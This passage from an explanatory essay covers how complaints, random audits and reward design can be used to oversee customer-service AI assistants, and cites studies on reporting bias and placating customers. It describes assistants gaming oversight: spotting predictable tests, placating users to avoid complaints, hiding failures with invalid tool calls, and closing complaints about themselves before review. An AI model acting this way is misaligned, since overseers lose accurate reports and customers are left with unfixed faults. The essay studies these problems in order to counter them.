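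Both methods assume that unreported cases resemble reported ones, so that every bad case of a given kind is equally likely to be reported. Harm that nobody can notice breaks this assumption because it is never reported. A model trained on complaints would predict zero complaints for such cases, and dividing zero by *c* still gives zero. Duplicate reports can't help either, because these cases don't get even one report.

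The duplicate method also needs several people to see the same problem and report it independently. A tree on a public street meets this condition, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. A software bug that affects thousands of users comes closer to meeting it, though people who read about the bug online may file reports they wouldn't have made on their own.

### Privacy, blind spots and predictable audits

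Auditing cases that nobody reported means examining conversations that people may have expected nobody else to read. Anthropic has privacy rules to protect such conversations, though the rules slowed its search for bugs in 2025. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having AI models read the conversations and giving staff only summaries of large groups of them, as Sharma and colleagues did. OpenAI removed identifying details before its replays, used conversations only from people who allow their data to improve its models, and reported only overall results.

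These protections leave some gaps. People who refuse permission may use chatbots differently from people who give it. Humans also have to check the AI inspectors against real conversations. In one study of Claude, Anthropic ran this check only on conversations that users had opted to share, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug, so it didn't cover conversations that users said nothing about.

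Secret shoppers avoid much of the problem because the conversations are their own. Outside researchers can also use public collections of conversations. OpenAI tested this by having five of its models answer about 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, and comparing the rates of bad behavior with those in real use. It warned that older public conversations might not bring out the same faults.

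Another objection is that inspectors may miss whatever users miss. If inspectors catch only half of the failures, finding a fault that occurs in 1% of cases takes 598 audits instead of 299, and if they catch none, no sample is large enough. They need evidence that the user didn't have, such as the error message from a booking tool. But in the 2024 experiments, the AI judge had the error message and still let through conversations in which the chatbot steered users away from booking.

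The overseer should therefore mix in cases with planted faults, including subtle ones, to measure how much its inspectors miss. It can also have someone else recheck some of the results, as the redesigned pollution audits in Gujarat did.

False alarms need checking too. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are bad, and an AI inspector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 1,089 conversations, of which only about 8% are bad. A person would have to review the flagged conversations before anyone could trust the count.

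Finally, a provider may prepare for an audit it can predict, just as US counties had cleaner air on days when they knew the monitors would run. It could recognize a test that always sends the letter "x" and make sure the reply never changes. Chauvin and colleagues answer that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would. It is safer to vary the tests and make them look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this a requirement, so that a provider can't spot suspicious requests and send them to a better model.

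Providers can obstruct a test without recognizing it as a test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there, whatever the reason for the change. Audits of finished work are harder to prepare for. If the overseer chooses conversations at random after they have ended, the system can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

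## Ways to use complaints in training

When an audit or a complaint reveals a bad conversation, the developer can fix the cause by hand, add the case to its tests, or put it into the reward and leave the correction to training. The last option takes the least work, but it rewards the system for avoiding complaints even if it doesn't fix what caused them.

### Whether to train on complaints at all

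A measure is a better check on a system if nobody has trained the system on it. Suppose a developer produces many versions of an assistant, and 20% of them serve users well. Of the good versions, 80% draw few complaints, but so do 20% of the bad ones. If the developer releases a version because it draws few complaints, the chance that it is good is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose the developer trains every version to avoid complaints, and the bad versions learn to avoid them by placating users. All the versions then draw few complaints, so the check no longer separates good from bad, and the chance falls back to 20%.

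Holding complaints back isn't always better, though. If training on them raised the share of good versions from 20% to 60%, the developer would be better off training on them, even without the check. The 50% figure also assumes that the versions differ enough for some to be good, but versions from one team often share the same faults.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that their predictors of user reactions gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. A poor reply to a cheerful user could therefore score well.

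A lower weight reduces such problems without removing them. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a moderate weight, the share of messages containing "bye" still rose, to 2.0%, but the model didn't say goodbye over and over. Training on reactions to the current version of a model may also help. Jackson and colleagues do this with Composer, because reactions to older versions raise the risk that training will strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

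Developers who ignore complaints may also miss serious errors that users would catch. One of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones, which someone who ran it would soon notice. In the same study, AI judges often failed to recognize answers that feedback had fixed, so a developer who relies on such judges may wrongly conclude that complaints aren't worth using.

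A reasonable compromise is to investigate complaints, turn each confirmed fault into a test, and let only the investigator's finding affect the reward. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared this approach with training on raw complaints.

### Severity, slopes and steps

Suppose an assistant receives 100 complaints about its curt tone and two from people whose flights it wrongly canceled. If every complaint carries a one-point penalty, training will mostly improve the tone. If investigators instead set the penalty at 0.1 points for a curt reply and 20 for a wrongly canceled flight, the penalties total 10 points for tone and 40 for cancellations. Investigators can also set no penalty for groundless complaints, which removes the pressure on the assistant to give in to customers it was right to refuse.

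Investigating complaints is slow and takes a lot of labor. A finding may arrive after the developer has replaced the version that made the mistake. Investigators can also be fooled, and the assistant would then learn to satisfy them instead of the users.

The penalty can rise with each fault (a slope) or jump when faults reach some level (a step). Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) describe an earlier debate among economists over this choice in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. James Mirrlees had shown that a step can come close to the ideal result. Holmstrom and Milgrom replied that the employer would need to know the worker's preferences, beliefs and technology very precisely, and that small errors could make the step work badly. Developers seldom know even the reporting rate, so a slope is the safer choice for a reward. A step still suits an alarm, such as a rule that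 staff suspend the assistant after one confirmed case of severe harm.

### Silence and polite thanks

Most conversations end without a clear verdict. A developer who counts them as successes rewards every failure that nobody noticed.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp) tested a more careful approach, in which small language models learned each night from their own work that day. In the main experiments, a model attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop, simulated customers reacted in words, and a judge chose which attempts to train on. One judge knew the true outcome. Another was a separate model that saw only the customer's request, next move and words. Training never changed this judge, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was graded.

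The separate judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, "I guess that'll do" and thanks for trying didn't count, and the shopping model was not trained on those attempts. The judge then classified each clear verdict as approval or rejection. Approved attempts became training examples, with half weight for mild approval, and a rejection led to a second try.

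An earlier judge rated only how satisfied the customer was, and it counted 15.8% of cases where the customer gave up or complained politely as successes. Three of the five training runs that used it collapsed on the first night, after the model trained on one to three customers who had thanked it warmly and left with nothing. The two-question judge made this mistake 1.0% of the time. But Kongsilp designed it after seeing the collapse and measured both rates on reactions from the same simulated customers, so the improvement might be smaller with other people.

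Test scores started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, scores reached 63 by day 14 and were still at 62 on day 60. Four of the five runs with the two-question judge reached 53–60 by day 14 but fell to 9–22 by day 60. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and dropped to zero.

Nobody knows why the gains faded in the four runs. Only 2–10% of their examples were failures, but the judge accepted about two examples a day, compared with about 20 when it was given the outcome. Having so few examples is an obvious possible cause, but runs with even fewer in an earlier experiment mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the judge that is given the outcome to two examples a day.

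The method did much worse in simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see the database that recorded what the agent had done. The judge correctly identified their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it approved were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task. With this method, the larger model's success on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. With training on true outcomes, airline success rose from 28% to 35%, but success across all tasks still fell, possibly because about three-quarters of the examples came from airline work.

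The study used small models, simulated customers and few runs. It also had no judge that treated every silent customer as satisfied, so it doesn't directly test what happens when silence counts as success, but it does show how much damage a similar mistake can do.

If training leaves out silent cases, a model can keep its failures out of the data, as Composer did by making invalid tool calls. Random audits can find these missing failures. Users' later actions could also reveal some, as Kongsilp proposes, because a customer who politely accepts the wrong shoes may still return them.

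### Whose complaints count

If only one kind of mistake draws complaints, a penalty for complaints will push the system toward the other kind. Prendergast's remedy for the police was to strengthen victims' influence as well as suspects'. An assistant's developer could likewise collect complaints about both harmful actions, such as a wrongly canceled booking, and inaction, such as a refund that never arrived. The developer should also penalize needless questions, because Composer's reward never discouraged them, however many Composer asked.

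Nobody complains about an undeserved refund, so the developer has to find those through audits. It can then compare how often the assistant wrongly refuses refunds with how often it wrongly grants them. For example, an assistant that refuses 8% of valid requests but grants only 0.5% of invalid ones may be saving the company money. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose using such comparisons as a warning sign that an organization is serving itself at the public's expense. If its errors ran strongly in one direction, or fell much more heavily on some groups, the organization would by law have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

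A developer could also give more weight to complaints from people who rarely make them. If one group reports 20% of faults and another 2%, each confirmed complaint would count 5 times in the first group and 50 times in the second. But then a single complaint from the second group could change the score a lot, and weighting can't help a group that never complains. Auditing more of that group's conversations is more reliable.

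### Hidden and random thresholds

An overseer might keep its complaint threshold secret so that no system can settle just below it. Exams rely on a similar idea, since students who don't know the questions have to study the whole syllabus.

Ederer and colleagues worked out when this pays off. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only he knows which one is easier for him. The employer wants both done. If she announces equal pay for each, he does only the easy one. She can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas,

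pay = α + β*x*₁ + *k*β*x*₂ or pay = α + β*x*₂ + *k*β*x*₁,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results, α is fixed pay, β sets the strength of the incentive, and *k* is less than 1. The worker doesn't know which formula will apply. If he dislikes risk, he divides his effort more evenly so that his pay depends less on chance.

The employer has to compensate the worker for the remaining risk, so an open scheme is better if the worker has no private information or doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. Secrecy works especially well when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate.

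These conditions fit AI training poorly. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so it has no built-in risk aversion. If a coin flip determines whether two qualities are weighted 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, each has an average weight of 2, and the model has the same incentive as it would under equal weights.

Ederer and colleagues also consider only pay that rises in a straight line with results. They note that an open but more complicated formula could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, though people might struggle to understand it. That wouldn't be a problem for a training algorithm, so a developer could openly base the reward on whichever of two qualities is worse.

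Randomizing the threshold is more useful. Suppose the overseer acts if the complaint rate exceeds a threshold it draws at random between 0% and 10%. A system with 3% complaints then faces a 30% chance of action, and one with 2% faces a 20% chance, so every reduction helps. But the overseer could get the same effect by announcing a penalty that rises steadily with the complaint rate, and it wouldn't have to treat two equally bad services differently.

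Research on rules that classify people, such as credit scores, also gives mixed support to secrecy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define

price of opacity = prediction error with a hidden rule − prediction error with a known rule.

They give a condition under which this price is positive, so the open rule is better. People still try to learn and game a hidden rule. The price can also be negative, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, and accuracy sometimes requires a random rule. But *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a rule-maker can do better by revealing its random choices, because its interests partly match those of the people it classifies.

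Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy can also hide an organization's own failings. They don't count every strategic response as gaming. For example, a customer who learns what evidence a refund requires and then supplies it is using the rule as intended. They recommend giving different audiences different information, and note that an organization can publish error rates without helping anyone cheat. By the same reasoning, a company could publish its severity scale, its error rates and how to appeal, and keep secret only which conversations it will audit.

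### When the assistant answers its own complaints

Companies are starting to use language models to handle complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,500 scenarios based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. Simulated customers revealed their problems gradually. A judge model then scored the customer's treatment, the process and the outcome, each from 1 to 5.

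Many models offered compensation before the customer had explained the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had given about 19% of the relevant facts. In the retail scenarios, 94% of its customers accepted a resolution, compared with 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet the judge scored its handling lower (3.30 against 3.68), and it offered more money on average ($42 against $26). A company that counted only closed complaints would still have chosen Qwen3-32B.

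Models also tended to concede too much to aggressive customers and take too little initiative with passive ones. Training can reduce such faults. After the small model Qwen3-8B was trained on selected conversations and on preferences between responses, its score rose from 2.95 to 3.58 and its average compensation fell from $86 to $45.

The customers were complaining about companies, not about the model that replied. If an assistant also handled complaints about itself, it could close a complaint with a voucher before any investigator saw it, or leave its own mistake out of the summary. Training that penalized open complaints would reward both. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to send the customer's original words to someone other than the assistant.

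A copy of the same model isn't an ideal investigator. Ng and colleagues found that each of four judge models favored its own model family, by 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations relative to the other judges. The rankings stayed broadly similar, so the bias was modest, but using a different model or a person would avoid it. Ng and colleagues strongly discourage fully automated complaint handling in consequential settings without human oversight.

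### A scheme for a customer-service assistant

Here is how an airline might combine these choices. The numbers are invented, for an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month.

1. Every complaint goes straight to a separate team. The assistant may still help the customer, but it can't close the complaint.
2. Investigators compare the complaint with booking records and score any fault from 0 to 10. Faults include wrongful actions, failures to act, undeserved refunds and false claims of success.
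3. Auditors apply the same scale to a random 2% of conversations that drew no complaint.
4. The training penalty is the severity of each fault. Faults from the audits count 50 times, because each audited conversation stands for 50.
5. Another team audits 2,000 more random conversations, and nobody trains on its findings. The airline releases a new version only if these results hold up.

Suppose 500 customers complain, and investigators confirm 300 faults with an average severity of 4, for a penalty of 1,200. Auditors check 1,990 silent conversations and find 40 faults with an average severity of 3, which add a penalty of 40 × 3 × 50 = 6,000. Complaints therefore account for a sixth of the total penalty, and the estimated reporting rate is 300 ÷ (300 + 40 × 50), or 13%.

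Suppose the assistant learns to placate 100 of the customers with confirmed faults, without fixing anything. The penalty from complaints falls by 400, but auditors will on average pick two of those conversations, which adds 2 × 4 × 50 = 400. The assistant therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the faults. The penalty for a fault must still be larger than what the assistant gains from it.

If auditors miss a fifth of faults, they recover only 320 of the 400, and placating again brings a net gain. The airline could estimate the miss rate by planting faults, then raise the multiplier from 50 to 62.5 to compensate. This works only if auditors find real faults about as easily as planted ones.

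The estimate of 2,000 silent faults is also noisy. It is based on 40 faults found in audits, so chance alone could move it by about 600 in either direction. The airline should therefore train on large batches. For customers who seldom complain, it could audit 10% of silent conversations and use a multiplier of 10.

| Part of the scheme | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
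| Learning nothing from unclear reactions | It helped small models for two weeks with simulated customers, then the gains faded | That it would help a large assistant with real customers |
| Correcting a reward with audits | Han's sample of independent labels reduced bias in a harm score | That the multiplier of 50 would work in training on complaints |
| Scoring by investigated severity | No direct test in these studies | That it would reduce placating |
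| Keeping complaints away from the assistant | Ng and colleagues found early compensation, but didn't test this remedy | That a separate team would prevent it |
| Audits that nobody trains on | No direct test in these studies | That they would reveal when training had fooled the other auditors |

A developer could test the whole scheme in simulation by training one copy of an assistant on complaint counts and another on the scheme, then lowering the share of simulated customers who complain. If the scheme works, the true fault rate should rise more in the first copy than in the second.
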